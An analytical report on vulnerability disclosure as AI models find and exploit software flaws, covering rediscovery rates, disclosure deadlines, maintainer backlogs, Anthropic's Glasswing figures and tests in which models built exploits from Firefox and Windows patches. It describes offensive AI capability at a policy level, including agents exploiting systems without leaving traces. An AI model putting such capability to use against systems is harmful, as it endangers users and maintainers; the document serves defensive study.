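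Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that AI agents undermine four assumptions behind the Cyber Resilience Act: that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, that exploitation is a distinct, detectable event, and that fixes keep up with discovery. He thinks the Act can "bend" to handle more flaws because it lets manufacturers address the most serious ones first. He also expects the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines to survive, though under strain. But he says the exploitation trigger "breaks" because, once automated attacks are constant, evidence of exploitation will be either everywhere, as agents probe every exposed product, or nowhere, as they leave fainter traces.

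The first half of this dilemma is weak. The Act requires evidence that a malicious actor has successfully exploited a flaw, so probing a product is not enough to trigger a report. ENISA also wants only one notification per exploited flaw from each manufacturer, however many times the flaw is attacked. The workload would become unmanageable only if attackers successfully exploited far more different flaws. AI may well bring that about, but then the platform would need more staff and automation, and the reporting trigger would still identify the flaws that were hurting people.

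The more worrying problem is that a manufacturer cannot report an attack it never notices, and a careful AI agent might break in without leaving evidence. Human attackers already do this, so some exploitation has always gone unreported. Mayoral-Vilches does not measure how much more AI agents would hide. If they hid most of their exploitation, the register would be a poor guide to which flaws were dangerous.

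His argument is stronger against another part of the Act, which requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable flaws. An AI agent could find a serious flaw a week after the manufacturer assessed the product, and buyers could then learn little from the assessment about the product's current security. But the Act also requires manufacturers to keep handling flaws after the sale, so the initial assessment matters less than he suggests.

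Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security agents, and he recommends continuous defence by such agents. In his tests on two robots, a defensive system cut an attacking agent's success from 79% to 14% on one and from 75% to 8% on the other. This is evidence that the defence helped those robots, but it does not test whether the reporting duty works. He predicts, among other things, that officials will have to reinterpret "actively exploited", and he would count a stable, workable standard through 2028 as evidence against this. ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028.

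The European Commission is also concerned about AI models that can find and exploit flaws. The minutes of its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) describe planned actions in response, but no change to the reporting deadlines.

In the US process, a board that reviews flaws individually could not give the same attention to thousands of flaws found by AI. Keeping a flaw secret also makes sense only while adversaries are unlikely to find it, so a yearly review is too slow if another AI model could find the flaw within weeks.

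## How long a flaw stays secret when AI models can find it too

How long a flaw is worth keeping secret depends on the rediscovery rate, or how often a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already holds privately. Two studies estimated this rate in 2017, before AI models could find flaws in bulk. Their estimates for the first 90 days differ by a factor of more than ten.

### Two measurements from 2017

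In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits that a private group of researchers had built between 2002 and 2016. They looked for a public patch, advisory or discussion of the flaw behind each exploit and found that about 40% of the flaws had become public over the 14 years.

They then imagined an owner who checks this collection once a year and throws out whatever has become public. The owner would throw out 5.76% of it in the median year. With checks every 90 days, the median would be 0.87% at each check.

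These medians probably understate the average risk, because in a small collection most short periods pass without any disclosure. When Ablon and Bogart tried 30-day periods, the median was zero. Assuming a constant risk of exposure, they also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, which implies a 13.5% chance of exposure in the first year, more than twice the headline figure. Part of the gap arises because the lifetime estimate uses only 127 of the exploits, excluding those whose status was uncertain.

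In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from four open-source products and counted how many had at least two separate finders before a patch came out.

| Software | Years | Flaws | With a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
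| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. In the July version, Herr and colleagues put the rate at roughly 15 to 20% a year, with a peak of 19.6% in 2016. Some of the Chrome duplicates in that version were the same flaw reported twice by Google's automated testing system or by a single person.

More than 60% of duplicate reports for Chrome and Android flaws arrived within a month of the first report. Within three months, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones.

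Even the corrected shares are not true yearly rates, because people seldom report a flaw once a patch is out. If Google fixed a flaw in a week, others had only that week to report it too. Poor records also hide some rediscoveries. OpenSSL's list credits only one of Heartbleed's two finders, so that well-known rediscovery is not counted. On the other hand, some duplicates were not fully independent, because researchers look for flaws where others are finding them.

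### Why the estimates differ

Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled team already knew about. That team's exploits mostly attacked closed software such as Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues instead measured how often any two people reported the same flaw in popular open-source products, most of which had bug bounties. Duplicate finds are more common when many people search the same code with similar tools.

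The duplicate counts are a better guide than the RAND sample for setting disclosure deadlines, because deadlines apply to flaws that people report. The RAND sample more closely resembles what an intelligence agency might hold. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that, even for agencies, the sample measures how often flaws become public, while critics worry about adversaries who find flaws and keep them secret.

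Some people in the exploit trade thought 6.9 years was far too long for an exploit's average lifespan. Brown, of the exploit supplier Exodus, told Motherboard (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*) that the average was closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. Rediscovery may not explain all of these short lifespans, since exploits also stop working when programmers happen to rewrite the code. Researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said they lost most of their exploits this way.

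### From a yearly rate to a 90-day risk

Converting a yearly rate into the risk for another period requires an assumption, and the simplest is that every day carries the same chance of rediscovery. If *λ* is the rate and *t* is the time, the chance that somebody has found the flaw again by time *t* is

1 − e^(−*λt*)

where e is about 2.718. The term e^(−*λt*) is the chance that nobody has. A 5.7% chance in one year corresponds to a *λ* of 0.0587 per year. Ninety days is 0.247 of a year, so the 90-day risk is 1 − e^(−0.0145), or 1.4%.

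If the median time to rediscovery is 30 days, half of all flaws stay secret for 30 days, a quarter for 60 and an eighth for 90. The risk of rediscovery within 90 days is therefore 87.5%.

| Assumed speed of rediscovery | Within 7 days | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND's median year) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 6.9 years on average (RAND's exploit lifetime) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
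| 1 year on average (Brown's estimate) | 2% | 8% | 12% | 22% |
| 30 days at the median (hypothetical) | 15% | 50% | 65% | 87.5% |

Cutting a deadline from 90 days to 45 lowers the risk by less than one percentage point in the top row and by about 23 points in the bottom row. The cut helps most when the median rediscovery time is 45 days, lowering the risk from 75% to 50%. If rediscovery takes only a few days, the flaw does not stay secret under either deadline.

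The daily rate in the hypothetical bottom row is far above the 2017 data, at about 140 times the RAND rate and 21 times the rate implied by Chrome's first three months. More searchers would raise the rate, but probably not by that much. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 people and organisations credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. If each searcher were as likely as before to find a given flaw, 2.6 times as many searchers would raise the 90-day risk from 1.4% to only 3.7%. The rate would reach that of the bottom row only if AI also made each searcher much more likely to find the same flaws as the others.

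A constant rate is also unrealistic, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. This may be why so many duplicates arrived in the first month. Suppose a fifth of flaws are easy, with a median of 30 days until a second finder discovers them, and the rest have a 5.7% chance of being rediscovered within a year. The overall chance of rediscovery within 90 days is then about 19%, nearly all of it from the easy flaws. If 60 days pass without a second finder, the chance that a particular flaw is easy falls from 20% to about 6%. A maintainer can draw that conclusion only if second finders report what they find.

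### Eleven reports of one flaw

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online store without paying. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the company that received his report told him he was the eleventh person to report the flaw in six weeks. After the first report, another came about every four days on average. At that rate, a newly reported flaw would have an even chance of being reported again within three days.

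Anand concluded that someone who finds a flaw can no longer expect to be the only one who has found it. His case shows that this can happen but not how often, because a flaw with many finders produces many people who can report the experience. Suppose 99 flaws have one finder each and one flaw has eleven. Of those 110 people, 11 (10%) would have an experience like Anand's, although only 1% of the flaws had more than one finder.

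Maintainers and the staff who sort incoming reports are better placed to judge, since they see every report a project receives. Anand quotes one who described waves of nearly identical reports within days of a discovery made with an AI tool. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) draws on his work on the Go programming language to argue that AI models find more or less the same bugs for everyone. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with an AI model as already public. The PHP2Shell flaws had several finders within weeks.

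None of these accounts gives a rate of duplicate reports, and a project can receive many reports with few duplicates among them. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) told an Openwall mailing list that his projects faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI models. If those reports mostly described different flaws, the maintainers would be overworked, but the flaws would be fairly likely to stay secret.

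#### Do models find the same flaws?

Repeated tests suggest that Valsorda is right about some flaws. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), several AI models each ran the same scan of the same JavaScript code five times. The models found 158 flaws that the security company Snyk's scanner also flagged, and 134 of them (85%) appeared in all five scans. Of the models' other findings, only 14% appeared every time and about half appeared just once.

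If one person finds a fairly obvious flaw with a particular model, another person using that model will probably find it too. Findings that appear in only some scans are harder to interpret, because many may be false alarms. If the flaw is real, a patient attacker could find it by scanning repeatedly, even if a single scan misses it. A flaw with a 20% chance of turning up in each scan has an 89% chance of turning up at least once in ten scans.

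*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models weaker than the best available could rediscover flaws that AI had already found in real software. Repeated scans found more of these flaws, and the same number of scans spread across different models found even more, because the models missed different flaws. A secret flaw is therefore more likely to be found by many people using different models than by one person using a single model.

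But the benchmark supplied the files that contained the flaws. An attacker without that hint has to search a whole project, or decide which project to search, which could greatly lower the rate.

### How soon downloadable models catch up

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners, partly to give defenders time before others had a similar tool. The value of such a restriction depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same work. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't refuse users or monitor what they do.

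The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM 5.3 in August, four months after Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which GLM 5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also placed GLM 5.3 about four months behind the leading American models.

Other measures give longer delays. The UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI estimated four to seven months, and twelve security benchmarks together suggest about eight. Lbath and colleagues also dated the first documented cases in which AI agents found real flaws without human help. Open-weight models followed the first system to do this by about ten months and took almost 14 months to match expert accuracy. Both figures are upper limits, because someone may have succeeded earlier without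 publishing. Valsorda's guess of one to three months is shorter than any of the measurements.

Suppose only the restricted model can find a certain flaw, and open-weight models take four months, or about 120 days, to catch up. If the restricted model's users report the flaw on the day the model becomes available, open-weight models will not be able to find it during a 90-day deadline. If they report it on day 60, open-weight models will be able to find it 60 days later, so a 90-day deadline is a month too long. With an eight-month delay, any flaw reported in the first 150 days would be safe from open-weight models for the full 90 days.

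This protection is weaker than it looks because other labs may have equally strong models that attackers can use, and flaws that older models could find never had it. The comparison between GLM 5.3 and Mythos Preview also tested how well they built exploits, and a model that does this well may be worse at finding new flaws. Still, open-weight models have done well at discovery too. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced for one production codebase were correct, though that figure doesn't measure how many flaws it missed.

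### Whether attackers have found it too

Much of the case for shorter deadlines, including Anthropic's case for its new policy, depends on attackers rediscovering flaws. But nearly all the evidence is about people who report what they find. Nobody knows the answer to Anand's question about how many others had found the online store's flaw and kept quiet.

The share of finders who are attackers makes a large difference. Suppose the median time to rediscovery by anyone is 30 days, which gives an 87.5% chance of rediscovery within 90 days. If a tenth of finders are attackers, the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw in that time is 19%. If a hundredth are, it is 2%. For the online store, with eleven honest finders, the chance that at least one attacker had also found the flaw would be about 70% if a tenth of finders were attackers, and about 11% if a hundredth were.

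Attackers may also search different code than defenders do. Duplicate finds are common in popular code, because finders can earn money or a reputation there and the project's own developers search it too. Few people may ever look at an image library with one unpaid maintainer, so its flaws could stay secret for years. But if an attacker searched it, perhaps because a valuable target used it, there might be no defender to find the flaw first. An average duplicate rate from popular projects would then overstate how often attackers find such flaws, and would be little help in judging the danger when they do.

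Valsorda thinks attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders in telling real flaws from false ones. This argument was stronger in June 2026 than it is now, because models have become better at checking their own findings. Attackers also need only one flaw that works, while maintainers have to consider every report.

Records of actual attacks do not yet show much AI rediscovery. Of the flaws that CISA listed as exploited soon after publication, between 24 and 30% each year from 2022 to 2026 were on its list by the day their CVE record appeared, and Lbath and colleagues found no upward trend. If attackers were finding many more secret flaws than before, this share should eventually rise. But the 2026 data cover only records published up to mid-July, before GLM 5.3 came out, and the list is incomplete. As of early November, Lbath and colleagues had found no source that attributed a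 measurable share of break-ins to AI agents.

Even if one attacker has rediscovered a flaw, publishing it would reveal it to all the others. In the worked example for Arora and colleagues' model, frequent rediscovery raised users' losses to $10,000 a day, but publication without a patch cost them $25,000. Rediscovery is therefore a stronger reason to fix flaws faster than to publish them unfixed. Publishing early makes more sense if many attackers already know about the flaw.

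### How to measure rediscovery by attackers

None of these studies measures how often attackers in 2026 independently find flaws that others are keeping secret. The most useful data would start with privately reported flaws. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could record when each one was reported and published. After publication, security companies could search their stored network traffic for earlier attacks that used the flaw.

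Dividing the number of flaws attacked while still secret by the total days of secrecy across all flaws gives a daily rate of attack. If 5,000 flaws stayed secret for 60 days each, and attackers used 30 of them in that time, the rate would be one per 10,000 days of secrecy, or a 0.9% chance for each flaw over 90 days. Amazon's decoy servers provided evidence of such an early attack for PHP2Shell, although an early attack can result from a leak rather than independent discovery.

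Traffic records would miss flaws that attackers had found but not yet used. Stolen or seized collections of exploits could reveal some of those. Herr and colleagues noted that one of five serious flaws exploited by the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked had already turned up in someone else's attacks. They warned against treating this as a 20% rate, because nobody outside the agency knew how large its whole collection was.

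Maintainers could more easily update the 2017 duplicate counts. Their bug trackers already hold the dates of most reports, and they could ask each finder which model, if any, found the flaw. The counts would still leave out people who find flaws but don't report them, but they would replace anecdotes like Anand's with a duplicate rate for each project.

Before choosing a deadline, finders could test how easily AI models can find a flaw by running a few open-weight models on the whole project without any hint. If the models found the flaw in several of ten runs, the finder would have good reason to press for a fix within days. If they never found it, the case for allowing more time would be weaker, since an attacker might run them a thousand times.

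## When reports arrive faster than maintainers can fix them

A maintainer can fix only so many flaws a day, and a finder's deadline raises that number only if more people are available to help.

### The limit on any deadline

Suppose a team can fix *μ* flaws a day. Within a deadline of *D* days it can fix at most

*μ* × *D*

A team that fixes two flaws a day can fix 60 in 30 days and 180 in 90. If it receives 500 reports at once, 440 flaws will remain unfixed after 30 days and 320 after 90. A volunteer who fixes one flaw every ten days can fix nine in 90 days. At that rate, the image library's only maintainer would miss the 90-day deadline for 24 of the 33 reports.

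Reports can also arrive in a steady stream. If *a* genuine reports arrive each day and *a* is larger than *μ*, the backlog grows by *a* − *μ* flaws a day. A team that works through them in order starts to miss deadlines with the reports that arrive around day

*μD* / (*a* − *μ*)

If maintainers receive three reports a day and fix two, a longer disclosure deadline delays missed deadlines but doesn't prevent them. A report that arrives on day 180 waits 90 days for a fix, so every later report misses a 90-day deadline. Under a 30-day deadline, the misses begin with reports that arrive after day 60, and under a 180-day deadline, with those that arrive after day 360.

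Small projects can miss deadlines even when they have enough capacity on average, because reports come in bursts and some repairs take far longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and repair times vary at random, the share of reports that miss the deadline is e^(−(*μ* − *a*)*D*), where *μ* is the number of flaws the project can fix per day, *a* is the average number of reports it receives per day, and *D* is the deadline in days. A team that can fix 2 flaws a day and receives 1.8 is busy 90% of the time, and so is a volunteer who can fix 0.1 a day and receives 0.09. With a 90-day deadline, the team misses almost none, while the volunteer misses 41%. With a 30-day deadline, the team misses 0.2% and the volunteer 74%.

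Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, built the same limit into a model of a company's computer network. In the model, AI multiplies the rate of discovery, and the backlog starts to grow once genuine reports arrive faster than staff can fix them. A team that can fix two flaws a day and used to receive one every two days could cope with discovery up to four times as fast. Beyond that rate, the team still catches up eventually if developers add no new flaws, because the old ones run out, but the reports keep coming if developers keep adding flaws.

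Faghani also assumed that overloaded staff sort reports less well, so serious flaws wait behind minor ones. In a simulation with discovery eight times as fast, doubling repair capacity left an average backlog of 0.33 flaws per system. Restricting connections between systems without adding repair capacity left an average of 0.88. These numbers depend on settings Faghani chose and describe a company, so they cannot show how close any real open-source project is to its limit.

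### What the public records show

Lbath and colleagues looked for signs of overload in public data up to early November 2026. They counted entries in the official CVE list, sampled 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories from 2016 onwards, and took repair dates from the public bug tracker for Google's Chrome browser. Few records list the tool used to find a flaw, so it is easier to tell from the data when something changed than whether AI caused it.

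The list gained 89,749 records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share of flaws rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026, so the extra flaws were not mostly trivial.

Yet fixes did not become noticeably slower. At the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the fix took only 16 to 26 days, perhaps because these reports were easier to check or described simpler flaws.

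The Zero Day Initiative's figures, however, are slow to show when maintainers are falling behind. The median covers only fixed cases, so it leaves out a flaw reported in August and still open in November. A flaw fixed in October had typically been waiting since spring or early summer, before the largest rise in CVE records. The latest quarter's median of 148 days is the longest in the series and well past the programme's 120-day deadline, but it is based on 28 cases from six weeks and may be due to chance. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, but this is only mildly reassuring because AI-found flaws compete for the same engineers' time.

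### Curated reports and bulk reports

The clearest sign of overload is the share of reports that maintainers ever fix. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that send a few carefully checked reports with programmes that send reports in bulk to outside maintainers.

| Programme | Date or period | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of the maintainer's own workflow** | | | | |
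| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 2021 | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| **Curated** | | | | |
| Project Zero | 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| **Bulk** | | | | |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, checked by a security firm | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
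| Anthropic, sent directly | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to how finders send their reports. The programmes examine different software, and their reports differ in accuracy, severity and age. A programme that sent most of its reports last month will have a low share however good the reports are.

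Maintainers were already leaving bulk reports unfixed before AI models found many flaws. In that period, Syzbot, which automatically tests the Linux kernel, got only 26% of its reports fixed within 90 days. OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source projects, sent nearly three times as many reports and got 71% fixed. Its reports reach developers as part of their normal work. A high volume of reports therefore does not by itself prevent most of them from being fixed, though the two services tested different code.

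### Counting the fixes in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic runs the largest AI programme in the table. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and reports them to the maintainers.

Published counts of the resulting fixes differ by a factor of three, though both come from Anthropic's own site. Anthropic (2026) listed 629 patched flaws on its public dashboard on 2 November. A week later, VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited flaws, gave the number as 217 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026) reported VulnCheck's figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

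| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched, per dashboard | Fixed, per ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | – |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,298 (ledger) | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The dashboard gives running totals. The ledger lists individual findings, each with a cryptographic fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered the details. It names the project and the kind of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. The ledger's lower count probably leaves out patched flaws whose details are still secret. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed the same mismatch in September and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. Since then, the number of flaws labeled as fixed in the ledger had risen by only 15, while the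 dashboard's count of patched flaws had risen by 208.

The patch rate also depends on which total is used. VulnCheck called all 37,966 candidates "reported findings", but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. The 629 patches are 1.7% of candidates and 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. The word "disclosed" also causes confusion, because on the dashboard it means reported privately to the maintainer, as a message on an Openwall mailing list pointed out in May. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sets of figures and found that VulnCheck's criticism was partly valid and partly based on a misreading.

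The claim about extra work for maintainers is well supported. Three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of reports, fell between October and November because Anthropic discovered that many of its reports repeated earlier ones. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries in the ledger. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while their maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Inflated ratings make it harder for an overworked maintainer to choose what to fix first. The dashboard's accuracy rate of 94.2% does not rule out this extra work, since it covers only findings that outside firms reviewed and counts as correct both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

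The age of the reports doesn't explain all of the shortfall either. Anthropic (2026) had sent maintainers 1,596 reports by 22 May, all at least 164 days old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for these early reports, only 39% of them had been patched. If a quarter of the early reports were duplicates, the share rises to 53%. That would still leave at least 47% of the distinct reports without a patch well past 90 days, although some were probably false alarms that needed none.

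Findings also queue before they are reported to maintainers. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those it sent through such firms. Duplicates account for some of the difference, but Anthropic says it also holds many confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. In May, it named people's capacity to check, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down, according to a passage reposted on longform.social. Slower reporting eases the load on maintainers, but an unreported flaw is no less dangerous, and its disclosure deadline has not started. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

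### Companies that searched their own code

Anthropic's ledger does not cover flaws that Glasswing members found in their own products. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied 13 of these members, including Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Mosk compared how the two groups' monthly disclosures changed from the six months before the launch to the six months after.

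Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. Flaws found by the Glasswing firms' own staff rose most, from about 4 a month to 32.

To test whether the extra work slowed repairs, Mosk used a different comparison group, with 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to Glasswing firms and other non-Chinese companies between October 2025 and June 2026. The best estimate is that the Glasswing firms became faster relative to the others, and the data rule out a relative slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, which had to package many of the fixes, still took a median of one day.

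This agrees with Lbath and colleagues' finding, but both rely on Zero Day Initiative records, so the two results are not independent. Mosk's test also covers only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that Glasswing members found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the first month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months, although members outside those firms had found some of them. A company that finds its own flaw has no outside deadline, so a long queue could build up without appearing in any public figures.

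### curl's reports

Billions of devices use curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), about 15% of its security reports used to be valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5%, as people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. The project stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026. The reports then became much better, but people kept sending them.

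Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, said in a 6 October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick, though reports rarely include a fix. Several people often run the same tools and report the same problem, and many reports are technically correct but describe ordinary bugs with no effect on security. VulnCheck noted that curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a scanning service run by Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities.

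So *μ* depends on how many reports a maintainer has to read for each real flaw. Suppose assessing a report takes five hours, fixing a flaw takes two, and the maintainer has ten hours a week. If one report in 20 is genuine, the maintainer spends 102 hours, or about ten weeks, for each flaw fixed. If half are genuine, that falls to 12 hours. Better reports therefore let the maintainer fix flaws much faster, but the maintainer will still fall behind if too many arrive.

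Finding flaws is now far cheaper than assessing them. In an example Stenberg quoted from the company Contrast Security, an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, before any fixes. Stenberg listed 28 projects with the same problem, including the Linux kernel, Python and Wireshark, and expected backlogs to grow because the number of maintainers is not keeping pace. Log4j maintainers have also complained that AI-generated reports used up volunteers' time and disrupted development, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026).

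### Whether AI can raise the limit

AI can also write fixes, which should increase *μ*. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, and that OpenAI had to reverse only 0.53% of the fixes from a repair system it runs for partners.

Models did worse on harder flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex flaws, including Copy Fail. Few attempts closed every known route of attack without changing how the software behaved. The patches often blocked only some routes, or passed the tests without removing the cause. Stronger models have appeared since, and the six flaws were unusually difficult, so the study is weak evidence about routine repairs.

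For a project like curl, a ready-made patch also saves only the shorter part of the job, because someone still has to decide whether the flaw is real and whether the patch is safe. AI can help with those decisions too, and *Copilot or Culprit?* finds that maintainers increasingly use it to investigate code. But they rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated files and programs meant to reproduce a bug, compared with 5.14% of the others, so they cannot yet accept the finder's evidence without checking it.

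*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes judging bug-finding programmes by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, which is a better measure than the number of flaws found. A programme that sends 100 reports, takes up 200 hours and gets 25 fixes would score 0.125. One that sends ten reports with tested patches, takes up 18 hours and gets nine fixes would score 0.5.

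### Which maintainers can meet a deadline

Large companies with paid security staff can still meet a 90-day deadline for most of the reports they receive from outside. Chrome's repair times and Mosk's results support this, but the long times in the Zero Day Initiative's latest quarter are a reason to keep checking whether it remains true.

Well-known open-source projects with a few paid or very committed developers can meet the deadline for a serious flaw by putting other work aside. The PHP team did so in 71 days while other reports piled up. These projects can no longer count on doing this for every report.

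A project with one or two volunteers can meet the deadline for an occasional, well-checked report, especially one that comes with a patch, but not for reports sent in bulk. A finder can ask how many reports are open and how quickly the project fixes them, which is often enough to predict whether it will meet the deadline. If 40 are open and the maintainer fixes one a week, a new report that waits its turn will be fixed in about 280 days, whether the deadline is 30 days or 90.

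## How quickly a published fix becomes an attack

A maintainer who publishes a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old code with the new, which is called patch diffing, and the changed lines usually lead them to the mistake, as the new length check in the image library would. Comparing compiled programs takes more work but is also possible, which is why the PHP Foundation objected to Chainguard's early builds.

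Open-source fixes are often visible before anyone can install them. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) examined 18 patches for the Firefox browser and found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in the public code and its release. Attackers could use that time to study the fix before ordinary users could install it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since begun releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

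This gap mattered less when exploits took a long time to build. The WannaCry ransomware began spreading 59 days after Microsoft released its fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

### Building exploits from patches

Himanshu Anand, the eleventh person to report the online store's flaw, tested how quickly he could turn a published fix into an attack. React, a widely used framework for building websites, had just released several security fixes. Anand downloaded the changes and built a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help, according to The Decoder. But the exploit only disabled a test application on his own machine. Anand also has more than a decade of experience and had read the React developers' public explanation of the flaws.

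Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more systematic test. They gave six of the company's models the Firefox patches, all for the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received the changed lines, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not see the advisory or the finder's report.

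Claude Mythos Preview found a way to trigger 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It turned eight of them into exploits that ran code of its choosing. The first exploit took just under an hour and the whole set about 12 hours.

Each of these times is the fastest of three attempts. The target was the JavaScript engine running alone, whereas an attack on a whole browser usually has to chain several exploits. The test was harder than real life in one respect, because Xiao and colleagues removed the test cases that Mozilla's developers had written with their fixes.

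The tests also covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for which the models had Microsoft's short advisories and compiled programs but no source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. None of the other models built one.

The best model open to the public, Opus 4.8, built only two of the Firefox exploits, and Anthropic had switched off its safeguards for the test. But Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models now trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Lbath and colleagues note that by October 2026, the open-weight GLM 5.3 had developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out.

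### Probes ten minutes after a fix

Cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml, had a flaw that let visitors read files outside the folder a website was meant to share. The finder reported it to the maintainers on 11 August 2026, and they posted a fix publicly on 14 August, according to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws. Posting the fix publicly let more people review it, and the fixed version came out about a week later.

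In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026), who maintains cohttp, reported that after he posted the fix, his own web server's logs showed requests that matched the flaw. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he put the delay at about ten minutes and inferred that automated watchers were following public repositories.

He may well be right, but his evidence is one server's log. Attackers have sent similar requests to web servers for decades, so the timing is convincing only if such requests were rare on his server before the fix appeared. At the end of August, vuln.today's *Cohttp* reported no public exploit code for the flaw and no entry in CISA's list of exploited flaws.

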